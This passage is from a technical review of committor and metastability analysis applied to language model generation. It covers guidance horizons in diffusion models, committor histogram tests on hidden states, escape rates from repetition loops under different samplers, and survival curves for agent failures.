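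The experiments tested LLaDA-Instruct, which wrote 64 tokens in 64 steps, on 13 tasks with 200 prompts each. Every task included some prompts that needed guidance, some that succeeded without it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way. Zhou and colleagues estimated a horizon for each prompt from one set of runs and tested it on another. Turning guidance off at the horizon lowered success by no more than 3 percentage points on any task, which met their criterion. On a sentiment task, success rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, which suggests that late guidance was harmful.

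The result follows partly from the experiment's design, because prompts without an early horizon kept their guidance to the end. In twelve tasks, between 4% and 49% of the prompts were of this kind. In the thirteenth, every prompt was of this kind, so the two policies were identical, with a success rate of 6.4%.

Zhou and colleagues report that between 55% and 78% of positions were still blank at the median horizon in three groups of tasks. They conclude that the model commits to meeting the requirement before it has chosen most of the words. The definition of the horizon supports a weaker claim, that guidance no longer makes much difference on average. If both committors are 0.5, the horizon has passed but success and failure are still equally likely, so an early horizon is not evidence that the text has entered a basin.

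Horizons also varied greatly between prompts, and the type of requirement explained only about 10% of the variation. Zhou and colleagues used the model's confidence and similar signals to predict where the horizons were. Their predictor was accurate enough to be useful when trained on the same task, but did no better than chance when trained on other tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' last experiment tested whether committors help to repair failures. The sampler normally cannot revise a position once it has filled it, so they blanked three positions in failing texts and let guided generation continue. Success rose from 23% to 39% when they chose the positions using committors, and to 38% when they used the model's own confidence. The committor method took about 100 times as much computation. Revising the text therefore mattered more than knowing the outcome probabilities precisely.

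### What this view gives up

The probability of an outcome within one budget of steps does not give a rate that predicts its probability within another. The man at state 2 has a 1/4 chance of reaching the bar within two steps. If he had that same chance in every two steps until he arrived, his chance within four steps would be 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, but it is actually 3/8. Similarly, the probability of a toxic story within 20 tokens does not determine the probability within 40. If the states were long-lived and the escape rate constant, one measurement would be enough to predict both.

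Without basins, there may also be no small set of states that summarises the process. In the metastable four-state chain, the basin label determined the committor to within 0.04. Without such labels, every partial text may need its own value, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. Sampling can average over them for one prompt, but the resulting number applies only to that prompt and does not explain the outcome as "the model is stuck on the wrong method" would.

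The values also do not carry over to another sampler. Zhou and colleagues found that filling 16 positions at a time instead of one lowered the success rate under full guidance from 83% to 68%. With guidance turned off at the horizon, the rate fell from 82% to 76%. (Their text gives the first drop as 25 points, which does not match the rates in their table.) Small changes to the sampler can have large effects on rare outcomes. If an outcome requires five unlikely tokens and a lower temperature halves the probability of each, the probability of the outcome falls by a factor of 32.

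A developer can use stored texts from a weighted ensemble to estimate the probability of a new outcome, and can use their earlier stages to estimate probabilities for a shorter budget. A longer budget requires more generation, and a new temperature changes the probability of every stored text, so either change generally requires a new estimate.

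## Does a compressed hidden state keep enough of the past?

Liu and colleagues' sampler still works when its coordinate gives the same value to texts with different chances of reaching the rare outcome, although the estimates become noisier. But a probability can be read directly from a coordinate only if all texts with the same value have nearly the same committor.

The full context always meets this requirement, but it is too large to work with. Researchers usually replace it with the vector that one layer computes for the latest token, and often reduce that vector to a few numbers or a cluster label. Even the complete vector is a projection of the model's state, because the model also uses stored vectors for earlier tokens when it computes later tokens.

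### How projection creates memory

Suppose a process can enter a middle state from the left or from the right. After entering from the left it reaches B with probability 0.9, and after entering from the right with probability 0.1. If runs enter equally often from both sides, an observer who records only the state will assign it a committor of 0.5. That is the correct average, but it is off by 0.4 for every run. The average also depends on the mix of runs. If 80% of them enter from the left, it rises to 0.74. Recording the side of entry as well would solve both problems.

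A label for reasoning steps can hide the same kind of difference. The label "verification" covers both a model that has just noticed an error and one that is confirming a sound result.

Grouping states can create memory by itself, as the one-door chain showed. In *Markov state models revisited*, Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) give an example with eight positions in a row. At each step the process moves left, moves right or stays put, with probability 1/3 each (at the two ends it stays with probability 2/3). They pair neighbouring positions into four clusters and call the leftmost A and the rightmost B.

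A process that enters the second cluster from A lands on position 3, where the committor is 0.2, while one that enters from the other side lands on position 4, where it is 0.4. The average committor in the cluster at equilibrium is 0.3, but treating the cluster labels as a Markov chain gives 1/3. The error in the travel time is much larger, because the process takes 60 steps on average to reach B from position 2 and the chain of labels predicts 36. The chain is too fast because it allows a process that has just entered a cluster to leave on the far side at the next step, when the process is still at the near edge.

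The usual remedy is a longer lag. Aristoff and colleagues explain that the lag must be much longer than the time the process takes to settle within a cluster but much shorter than the time it stays there, and that a single lag may not meet both conditions. The labels in Chang and colleagues' reasoning data last only two or three steps on average, which leaves almost no room for such a lag.

### The committor histogram test

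Chemists test a coordinate by checking whether states that share its value have similar committors. They plot the estimated committors of these states in a histogram. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) explains that a good coordinate gives one narrow peak, while a poor one gives a flat histogram or two peaks.

The test can detect small errors in the coordinate. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) uses a particle in a two-dimensional landscape where horizontal position is a good coordinate. With 1,000 configurations and 100 runs from each, the histogram had a single peak at 0.5. Tilting the coordinate by three degrees produced two peaks, near 0 and 1.

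The average committor would not reveal such a failure, because even committors spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.5 (*Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, 2024). A single peak can also be in the wrong place. *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) compares two estimates of a committor by sampling points where each estimate equals 0.5. The histogram of committors at these points peaked at 0.5 for one estimate but at 0.75 for the other, so the second estimate's values were badly wrong.

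Some of the width of any histogram is counting noise. Leitold, Mundy and colleagues (2020), in *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction*, remove it with the formula

σ² = σ_H² − μ(1 − μ)/N.

Here σ_H is the standard deviation of the histogram, μ is its mean, N is the number of runs from each configuration, and σ is the spread of the true committors. (The exact result multiplies the right side by N/(N − 1), which matters only when N is small.)

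### Running the test on a language model

The same procedure works for generated text:

1. Fix the model, the sampler and the token budget, and define the outcomes A and B.
2. Generate many texts, cut each one at some point, and compute the coordinate there.
3. Select contexts that have nearly the same coordinate value and the same number of tokens left.
4. Sample N continuations from the full text of each context.
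5. Plot the fraction that reaches B from each context, and subtract the counting noise from the variance.

The continuations must start from the full text. Starting them from the compressed state would assume that this state is missing nothing important, which the test is meant to check.

Text has no equilibrium distribution to draw contexts from, so the result of a histogram test depends on the prompts. A coordinate might pass on arithmetic problems and fail once history questions are mixed in. The forking-token experiments by Bigelow and colleagues are similar, but they compare positions along one text, whereas a histogram test would compare different texts at the same coordinate value.

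The number of continuations needed, N, depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. For a context with committor q, the standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/N). The table shows the expected standard deviation of the histogram for three sets of contexts, each with a mean committor of 0.5.

| Continuations per context | All committors 0.5 | Half 0.4, half 0.6 | Half 0.1, half 0.9 |
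|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| True spread | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Twenty continuations are plenty to tell whether the middle state leads to B with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Showing two separate peaks at 0.4 and 0.6 would take more than twenty, though a hundred would be enough. Measuring a single committor near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 continuations. Chemists often use few runs. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026), a study of how salt crystals form, uses 100 configurations with 20 runs from each.

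Two continuations from each of many contexts are enough to estimate the spread of the committor histogram, but not its shape. If every committor is 0.5, the two continuations reach the same outcome half the time, whereas if half the committors are 0.1 and half are 0.9, they do so 82% of the time.

Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, consider the test reliable but inefficient, because someone has to guess a coordinate before testing it. They instead measure committors at many configurations and train a neural network to predict them from candidate variables. One could train a readout of a language model's hidden states the same way, with the fractions from sampled continuations as targets.

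### Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

With ordinary text, nobody knows the true states that a compressed description ought to recover. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences from a *hidden Markov process* with four states and six symbols. Such a process is a Markov chain whose states are invisible but which emits a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state.

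The easy, medium and hard versions have the same transition probabilities. In the easy version, three of the states each emit a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time, so the symbols give little information about the state. The medium version lies in between. X trained five two-layer transformers on each version, and all 15 came close to the best possible predictions.

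X then sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states and counted the transitions between them in new sequences. The table gives the error in the recovered transition probabilities as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The last two columns give the results of a swap test, in which X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

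| Version | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, shuffled labels | Change, same-cluster swap | Change, different-cluster swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In the easy version, an untrained transformer does almost as well as a trained one. Even with random weights, its activations depend on the symbols it has read, and in this version the latest symbol is a strong clue to the state. Clusters of these activations can therefore reproduce the transitions in the data although the network has learned nothing. Finding a plausible transition matrix in a model's activations is thus not evidence that training created internal states. The medium version gives better evidence, since training lowered the error by 0.049 on average.

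The labels may still be useful as a coordinate despite the untrained result, because a forecast can use information that was already in the input. But anyone making such a forecast should check whether the hidden state predicts the outcome any better than the text itself.

The swap test is closer to the committor test, because it checks whether activations with the same label have the same consequences. In the easy and medium versions, they largely do. But the test measures only the next prediction, and two contexts can have the same next-symbol prediction and still lead to different outcomes later. The activation site's name also suggests that the site is the output of the last layer. If so, a swap gives the model the other sequence's prediction, and the test shows only that the clusters group similar predictions.

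X also replaced activations with a cluster centre and measured the mismatch between the model's prediction and the true symbol probabilities for that state. In the easy version, the correct centre reduced the mismatch from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the correct and wrong centres gave almost the same mismatch (0.0223 and 0.0228).

The hidden process is exactly Markov, but the cluster labels are not. In the easy version, knowing the previous label improves the prediction of the next one by 0.104 nats (a unit of information), and knowing the label before that adds another 0.011. In the medium version, the gains are 0.032 and 0.005. The older label adds only 10% to 15% as much as the previous one, so a first-order chain is a reasonable approximation.

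A better summary of the past for these sequences is the *belief*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the four states after seeing the symbols so far. The belief keeps everything in the past that helps predict the future. It is also Markovian, because the next belief depends only on the current one and the next symbol. A cluster label roughly rounds the belief to a single state, which discards how certain the observer was. In the easy version, a linear readout of the trained activations recovers the belief with an R² of 0.925, although untrained activations do about as well here too. Compression to a few numbers can therefore be harmless if they keep the information that helps predict the future. Carson and Reisizadeh chose their 40 directions because activations vary most along them, which does not guarantee that the directions keep this information.

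These experiments are about memory, not long-lived states, since the average stay in a hidden state lasts 1.3 to 3.3 steps. The clustering method was also given the true number of states. X does not claim that the results show discrete states in language models trained on natural text.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, found in a more realistic setting that the input could explain what the hidden states seemed to predict. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. When the hidden states at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). But the similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better (−0.63), and after controlling for it, the hidden states added nothing detectable. Similar hidden states didn't indicate a correct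 answer either. Average similarity was 0.932 for questions the model consistently got wrong and 0.903 for those it usually got right.

### Reading the eventual answer from hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied a number that changes as a model approaches its answer. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even and made it fill in a five-line template that ended in "yes" or "no". After every token, they computed

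δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to writing each answer at that point. They say the model has committed once δ favours its eventual answer with at least 88% confidence and never switches sides afterwards.

By this definition, the model committed to an answer 17 to 20 tokens before the answer appeared in three versions of the task, and 31 tokens before in a fourth task that compared two sums. The template may explain some of this lead, because the fourth line already states whether the total is even, but the answer counts as visible only on the fifth.

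The signal δ predicts what the model will write, not whether it is true. Just before the answer appeared, δ always favoured the answer the model went on to give, although the model got only 84% of the comparisons right. In eight texts, the model committed to a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before writing it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained linear readouts to estimate δ from the hidden state at layer 21. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true values.

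| Version of the task | Readout trained on the same version | Readout trained on the other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Different answer words | 0.93 | 0.73 |

A readout trained on all three versions together scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on each. So a single set of weights can work for all of them, but finding it requires examples of each version. Rescaling the hidden states did not fix the transfer problem. Anyone who uses such a readout to monitor a model would have to recalibrate it, or at least retest it, when the prompts change.

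The readout also gave little control over the answer. Pushing the hidden state along a direction that predicts δ changed none of the final answers. At the highest strength tested, it moved δ by only 0.12, while the average distance to the decision boundary was about 2.6.

δ measures which answer the model would give now, whereas the committor it resembles depends on which answer the model will give after finishing the remaining lines. The experiments always took the most likely token, so the outcome was certain from the start and the true committor was 0 or 1 throughout. With random sampling, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work, a histogram test at equal values of δ would show whether δ determines the probability of each answer.

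### Predicting an outcome and moving without memory

A coordinate can predict outcomes perfectly although its own motion is not Markovian. Consider four states between A and B, each with two equally likely next moves:

| State | Committor | Next moves |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.25 | A or u |
| u | 0.5 | A or B |
| v | 0.5 | w or z |
| z | 0.75 | B or v |

Both u and v have a committor of 0.5, so an observer who sees only the committor cannot tell them apart, and the histogram test detects no problem. The previous value does distinguish them. If it was 0.25, the process is in u and will finish on the next step. If it was 0.75, the process is in v and cannot finish for at least two steps. The past therefore helps to predict the next move and the time remaining, even though the current value is enough to predict the outcome.

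A label can also pass the Chapman–Kolmogorov test but predict the outcome poorly, as the basin label did in the altered four-state chain discussed earlier.

Whether a compressed hidden state must be Markovian depends on the method. Sampling complete continuations from the full text gives the right probability even if the hidden state isn't Markovian. To save computation, many algorithms instead learn the committor from short trajectories, most of which reach neither A nor B. *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (2025) explains that these algorithms rely on the Markov structure of the process. Applying them to a compressed hidden state would therefore require it to be approximately Markovian.

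Predictions about time are especially sensitive to missing memory. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Bowman says that including memory can improve quantitative results, particularly for rates. Predicting the outcome better does not necessarily make the calculated rate more accurate. Leitold and colleagues found a coordinate for water's effect on a reaction that gave better committor distributions than earlier coordinates but did not make their calculated rate more accurate.

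There is little evidence on whether a language model's next compressed hidden state depends only on the current one. X compared chains with different lengths of memory, but only in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The two-step Chapman–Kolmogorov check in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* could not rule out longer memory. No published study appears to apply the test over several lags to states defined from a language model's activations, or to check whether residence times in such states are geometric.

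## Does the chance of leaving a state stay constant during generation?

For most behaviours of a language model, one has to sample many continuations to learn how the chance of leaving changes over time, but for a repetition loop one can calculate it. One of Farid's GPT-2 texts repeats the sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power." The context grows with each copy, so it never recurs, but all runs that have stayed in this loop for ten copies have the same text. Running the model over that text gives the score of every possible next token at every position, and these scores determine the probability that a sampler will break the loop.

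### From token scores to an escape rate

At temperature T, the sampler picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(score/T). Let Δ_y be the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of a rival token y. Dividing every term by that of the loop token gives

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + Σ_y exp(−Δ_y/T)),

where the sum runs over all the rivals. If there are two rivals, with gaps of 2 and 3, the chance of leaving is 16% at temperature 1, 2.0% at temperature 0.5 and 0.03% at temperature 0.25.

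To complete a cycle, the sampler must pick the loop token at every position. The escape chance per cycle is therefore one minus the product of the staying probabilities. At low temperature the smallest gap in the cycle, Δ, dominates, and the escape chance becomes

r ≈ m exp(−Δ/T),

where m is the number of exits with that gap. A loop is about as hard to leave as its weakest token.

This is the exponential form of Kramers' law, with the gap as the barrier and the temperature as the noise. But the sampler leaves the state in a single draw, without climbing the barrier, so the factor in front of the exponential is the number of possible exits rather than a measure of the landscape's shape.

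Farid estimated the barriers of 22 GPT-2 loops from how their escape chances changed with temperature. His estimates differed from the smallest gaps by a median of 6.9%. This agreement is not evidence of a long-lived state, because the relation follows from the sampler's formula and would hold equally well for departures from any fixed text, repetitive or not. A loop differs from other text because the same choices recur in every cycle. If the gaps also stayed the same, the escape chance per cycle would be constant and the number of cycles before escape would follow a geometric distribution.

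### How repetition lowers the chance of escape

The chance of leaving a repetition loop falls with each cycle. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes a *self-reinforcement effect*, in which each copy of a sentence makes another copy more likely and so raises the barrier to leaving the loop.

Even a modest fall in the escape chance makes a large difference. The table compares a loop with a 2% escape chance in every cycle to one with a chance of 2%/c in cycle c, which is 2% in the first cycle, 1% in the second and so on.

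| | Constant chance, 0.02 | Falling chance, 0.02/c |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the loop after 10 cycles | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Still in the loop after 50 cycles | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Still in the loop after 1,000 cycles | 0.000000002 | 0.86 |
| Having lasted 50 cycles, lasts 50 more | 0.36 | 0.99 |

If the chance of leaving stayed at its first-cycle value, about a third of the runs would last 50 cycles, but nine-tenths do.

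Whether a text is certain to leave in the end depends on how fast the chance falls. If r_c is the escape chance in cycle c, the probability of never leaving is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If no r_c equals 1, this is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. Farid applies the condition to three ways a barrier might grow.

| Growth of the barrier | Escape chance in cycle c | Is escape certain? |
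|---|---|---|
| Linear, Δ₁ + b(c − 1) | Falls by about the same factor every cycle | No, at any temperature |
| Logarithmic, Δ₁ + γ ln c | Roughly proportional to c^(−γ/T) | Only if T is at least γ |
| Saturating at Δ∞ | Levels off above zero | Yes, but the mean wait grows like exp(Δ∞/T) as T falls |

Suppose the escape chance starts at 2%. If linear growth halves it every cycle, 96% of runs never leave. Logarithmic growth with γ = T gives an escape chance of 0.02/c in cycle c, as in the earlier table. Escape is then eventually certain, but half of the runs are still in the loop after about 600 trillion cycles. For a text of a few thousand tokens, it makes no practical difference whether escape is eventually certain.

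Rare-event theory fits best when the barrier to leaving a loop saturates. Once the barrier has levelled off, the remaining wait is memoryless, meaning the chance of leaving no longer depends on how long the loop has lasted. The early cycles are the settling period, and a constant rate is useful only if the loop usually lasts much longer than that period.

### Loops in GPT-2 and Pythia

Farid had two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each using *greedy decoding*, which always picks the top-scoring token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop. The median loop in GPT-2 was 23 tokens long.

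The median barrier in GPT-2 rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. These barriers would give escape chances of 33%, 0.9% and 0.07% with a single rival and a temperature of 0.5. The early rise is well supported, because the barrier was higher in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops that allowed the comparison and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops. The twentieth-cycle figure is less comparable because only loops of 16 tokens or fewer can complete 20 cycles in 320 tokens.

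A saturating curve fitted best for 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia loops. The barriers approached their final levels over a time scale of three to four cycles, and the median final level in GPT-2 was 4.2. The final-layer activations settled too. In the typical GPT-2 loop, they changed from the previous cycle by about half their average size in the first cycle, but by only 1.3% by the twelfth. The token scores depend directly on these activations, so the barrier levels off as the activations settle.

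Temperature determines whether loops last long enough for a constant rate to develop. At a temperature of 0.31, the typical loop in both models had an 89% chance of lasting to the end of the 320 tokens. At 0.75, the typical loop in GPT-2 had a 6% chance, so many loops would end while the barrier was still rising.

Farid also calculated the temperature at which a loop has even odds of surviving N cycles. For GPT-2, the median falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024. It would fall even with a constant escape chance, because more cycles give more opportunities to leave, so the drop is not evidence of a deepening well. Most of the range is extrapolated. A 23-token loop can complete at most 13 cycles in 320 tokens, and beyond the end of each run Farid reuses the last escape chance he measured. The calculation therefore assumes a constant rate at long horizons and cannot be used to test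 for one.

For a saturated barrier, he derives the approximation

T½(N) ≈ Δ∞ / ln(mN / ln 2).

It fits the decline closely, but for GPT-2 it needs a barrier of 7.0, rather than the measured 4.2, and about 40,000 exits per cycle. At temperatures near 0.5, many unlikely tokens besides the closest competing token contribute to escape. The smallest gap still ranks the loops well by how hard they are to leave (correlation 0.89), but it does not give an accurate rate by itself.

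Farid's work is a single-author preprint, and the largest model in his loop analysis has one billion parameters. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied eleven larger models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 200 copies of a sentence, usually from Wikipedia, whether or not the model would have started repeating it unprompted. The log-odds of continuing the loop rose steeply over the first few copies. In most models they then kept rising slowly, reaching between 6 and 18 after 200 copies.

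These log-odds suggest that a dozen cycles may be too few to establish Farid's finding that barriers saturate. They don't refute it, because they are for the typical token in a sentence, while escape depends mainly on the token with the lowest log-odds. If barriers keep rising, loops will last longer than his extrapolation implies. If the model reads a fixed window of text, the rise must eventually stop, because the model receives the same input every cycle once copies of the sentence fill the window.

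Larger models may be harder to dislodge from a loop. In the Pythia family, the median saturated barrier rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion. But *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tend to loop less. Both can be true, because a model that rarely enters a loop can still be unlikely to leave one.

### How samplers change the escape chance

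The formula for P(stay) assumes that the sampler can choose any token. Many samplers use *top-p*, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a total probability such as 0.9. If the loop token alone has a probability of 0.92, top-p discards every other token, so the sampler must pick the loop token. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position locks and stays locked, the text never leaves the loop, and its residence time is infinite.

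With a top-p threshold of 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten copies. Without truncation, none did. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p makes locking easier. At temperature 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock in a loop token.

Locking matters less in practice than these figures suggest, because within a fixed token limit a very small chance of escape has nearly the same effect as none. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the model's recommended sampler, 59 of them looped until the limit. Without truncation, at the same temperature of 0.6, no loop could lock, but 53 texts still looped until the limit.

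A sampler can also make the escape chance rise. Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that would continue a repeated passage. With a fixed penalty, the model can still get locked in a loop once it favours the loop strongly enough, but a penalty that keeps growing eventually outweighs that preference. Chen and Wang modified DRY, a popular repetition penalty, by adding a term that grows exponentially with the number of copies. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, the number of loops that ran to the limit fell from 150 to zero. On two of the models, the loops that still formed ended after a median of five or six repetitions. The same model can therefore have a falling, constant or rising escape chance, depending on the sampler.

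A text can stay in the basin after a token breaks the loop. The sampler may change one word and then return to the same sentence, since the earlier copies are still in the context. When Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 began to loop, the share of texts that ended in an exact loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% were still highly repetitive. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports a similar outcome for larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B. At temperature 1, the DRY repetition penalty reduced the share of looping texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but changed judged quality by at most 0.2 points. The escape chance calculated from token scores is therefore the chance of breaking exact repetition, which may be much higher than the chance of returning to useful text.

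### Repetition without an exact loop

Whole texts can also recur. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds in total. The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with that earlier text, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for alternation comes from comparing all the rounds with one another.

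Repeated paraphrasing is closer to the standard theory than a repetition loop is. Each round receives only the previous paraphrase, so the context does not accumulate, and the probabilities of moving from one text to another stay fixed as long as the model and prompt do. The paraphrases still became more predictable over the rounds because the text moved to wordings that have few likely paraphrases. In a repetition loop, the next-token probabilities change because the context grows.

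The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round, or switched between four models. However, they do not report how long texts stay in a cycle, and 15 rounds would be too few to measure long stays. They also generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness that might cause an escape.

Reasoning models can get stuck without repeating any exact text. Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B on 18 school mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for each. At temperature 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts reached the limit. None ended in an exact loop. The model answered 28% of the problems correctly at this temperature and 61% at 0.6, although with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

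*Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows how the two kinds of repetition may be connected. In example texts from two larger reasoning models, sentences begin to cycle through the same few meanings well before the wording repeats exactly. The exact loop may be a late stage of a longer stay that begins before the usual detectors detect a loop.

The scores along one text are not enough to calculate the length of such a stay, because the model can express the same idea in many ways. Choosing a different word ends an exact loop, but the model may still be rethinking the same step. The same limit applies to stays in a wrong approach, a persona or a topic. Loops show that the chance of leaving a state can change greatly while the model is in it, but their rates and exponential law may not apply to these other behaviours.

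### Survival curves for other behaviours

For behaviours that are not exact loops, one can test for a constant escape chance with a *survival curve*, which shows the share of runs still in a state after each number of tokens:

1. Define the state and decide what counts as leaving it. A brief departure should not count if the text soon returns.
2. Pick one context in which the text has just entered the state, and fix the model and the sampler.
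3. Sample many continuations from that context and record when each one leaves. Record those that reach the token limit as unfinished stays.
4. Estimate the survival curve and plot its logarithm against time.
5. Repeat the procedure for other contexts without pooling the results.

If the chance of leaving is constant, the curve is a straight line. The curve flattens if the chance falls, as in a loop that reinforces itself, and gets steeper if the chance rises, for example because evidence for another behaviour accumulates. A curve that bends at first and then straightens suggests a settling period followed by a constant rate.

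The usual estimate is the Kaplan–Meier formula,

S(t) = Π_{s≤t} (1 − d_s/n_s),

where n_s is the number of runs still in the state just before step s, and d_s is the number that leave at that step. A run that reaches the token limit counts in n_s until then, so the formula uses it without pretending to know when it would have left. But texts that finish on their own need separate treatment, because a model may be more likely to finish in one state than in another.

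*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this estimate to study when agents first make a claim that ends an episode of up to 20 steps. It also fits a model with a separate baseline chance for each step. In such a model, the baselines would all be equal if the rate were constant.

Pooling runs from different contexts can make constant escape rates look like a falling one. Suppose half the contexts have an escape chance of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The average chance is 5.5% at the start. After 50 steps, almost all the runs with the higher chance have left, and the average among the runs still in the state is about 1.1%, although no run's chance has changed.

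This problem has already affected research on AI agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Ord, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. It objects that results pooled across tasks cannot distinguish such a decline from differences between tasks, and argues that repeated runs can.

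*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves of how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. The curve for a constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other two were a straight line and a sudden threshold, so the comparison did not include a gradually declining failure rate.

Exact loops avoid the pooling problem, because all the runs still in a given loop after c cycles have the same text. For other behaviours, runs from one prompt soon diverge, and those that remain in a state may be the ones that happened to reach wordings that are harder to leave. One can check for this by sampling new continuations from several texts that have spent the same time in the state. If the chance of escape differs widely between them, the state's name and the time spent in it are not a detailed enough description.

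Farid conjectures that coherent text is a metastable state and proposes testing this with survival curves, which would show how long texts stay coherent at several temperatures. Texts tend to leave the coherent state by falling into repetition at low temperature and by becoming incoherent at high temperature. In GPT-2, the share of 200-token texts that were coherent by his automatic measures peaked at 82% at temperature 0.8 and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. A single barrier with one escape rate could not explain this pattern, so the test should record the two exits separately. The same runs could be used to estimate the committor, which is the probability that a text falls into repetition before it becomes incoherent.

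## Can fast and slow motion separate within a fixed number of layers?

The pass through the layers is deterministic, unlike the choice of a token. Some mathematical models of this pass still have long-lived states, so slow and fast motion can separate without randomness. It is harder to say what a committor means in such a process, and whether 6 to 100 layers are enough for the separation to show.

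### What a graded committor over depth measures

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and let B be the outcome that "yes" gets the higher final score. The layers involve no chance, so a complete set of vectors has a committor of either 1 or 0. If B is instead the sampler drawing "yes", and the final probability of "yes" is 0.7, the committor is 0.7 at every layer, because the averaging rule has only one next state to average over. Under either definition, the committor stays constant from layer to layer, so it cannot track progress.

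A toy network shows where changing values come from. Its state consists of two numbers, x and y, and each of its three layers adds y to x. Both inputs start at x = 0. Input 1 has y = 1 and ends at x = 3, while input 2 has y = −1 and ends at x = −3. B is the outcome in which the final x is positive.

| What happens before the first layer | Committor, input 1 | Committor, input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The observer sees x and y | 1 | 0 |
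| The observer sees only x, and the inputs are equally common | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The observer sees only x, and input 1 is four times as common | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The observer sees x and y, and an experimenter then adds noise with standard deviation 3 to x | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The middle rows depend on the mix of inputs, because x alone does not distinguish the inputs. After one layer, x is 1 or −1, and x alone determines the outcome. The last row depends on the chosen noise level. With a standard deviation of 1, the committor for input 1 would be 0.999. Adding noise is a reasonable way to measure how robust an outcome is, but the result depends on both the network and the noise.

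The committor histogram test doesn't work here. If B is a definite final answer, a group of states with an average committor of 0.5 always produces two peaks instead of the single peak the test requires. We can still measure what fraction of inputs with a given coordinate value reach B, but that only shows how well a readout of the hidden state predicts the output.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

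The mathematical results concern a simplified transformer. Each token is a point on a sphere, the layer number becomes a continuous time t, and the tokens attract one another:

dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j w_ij x_j ), with w_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k).

The product x_i·x_j measures the similarity of two tokens. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The weights w_ij represent *attention*, the mechanism through which tokens exchange information in a transformer. A larger β makes each token attend more selectively to similar ones. At β = 4, a token 10 degrees away has 51 times the weight of one at right angles. P_i removes motion that would take a token off the sphere. This imitates the normalisation steps that keep vectors at a standard length.

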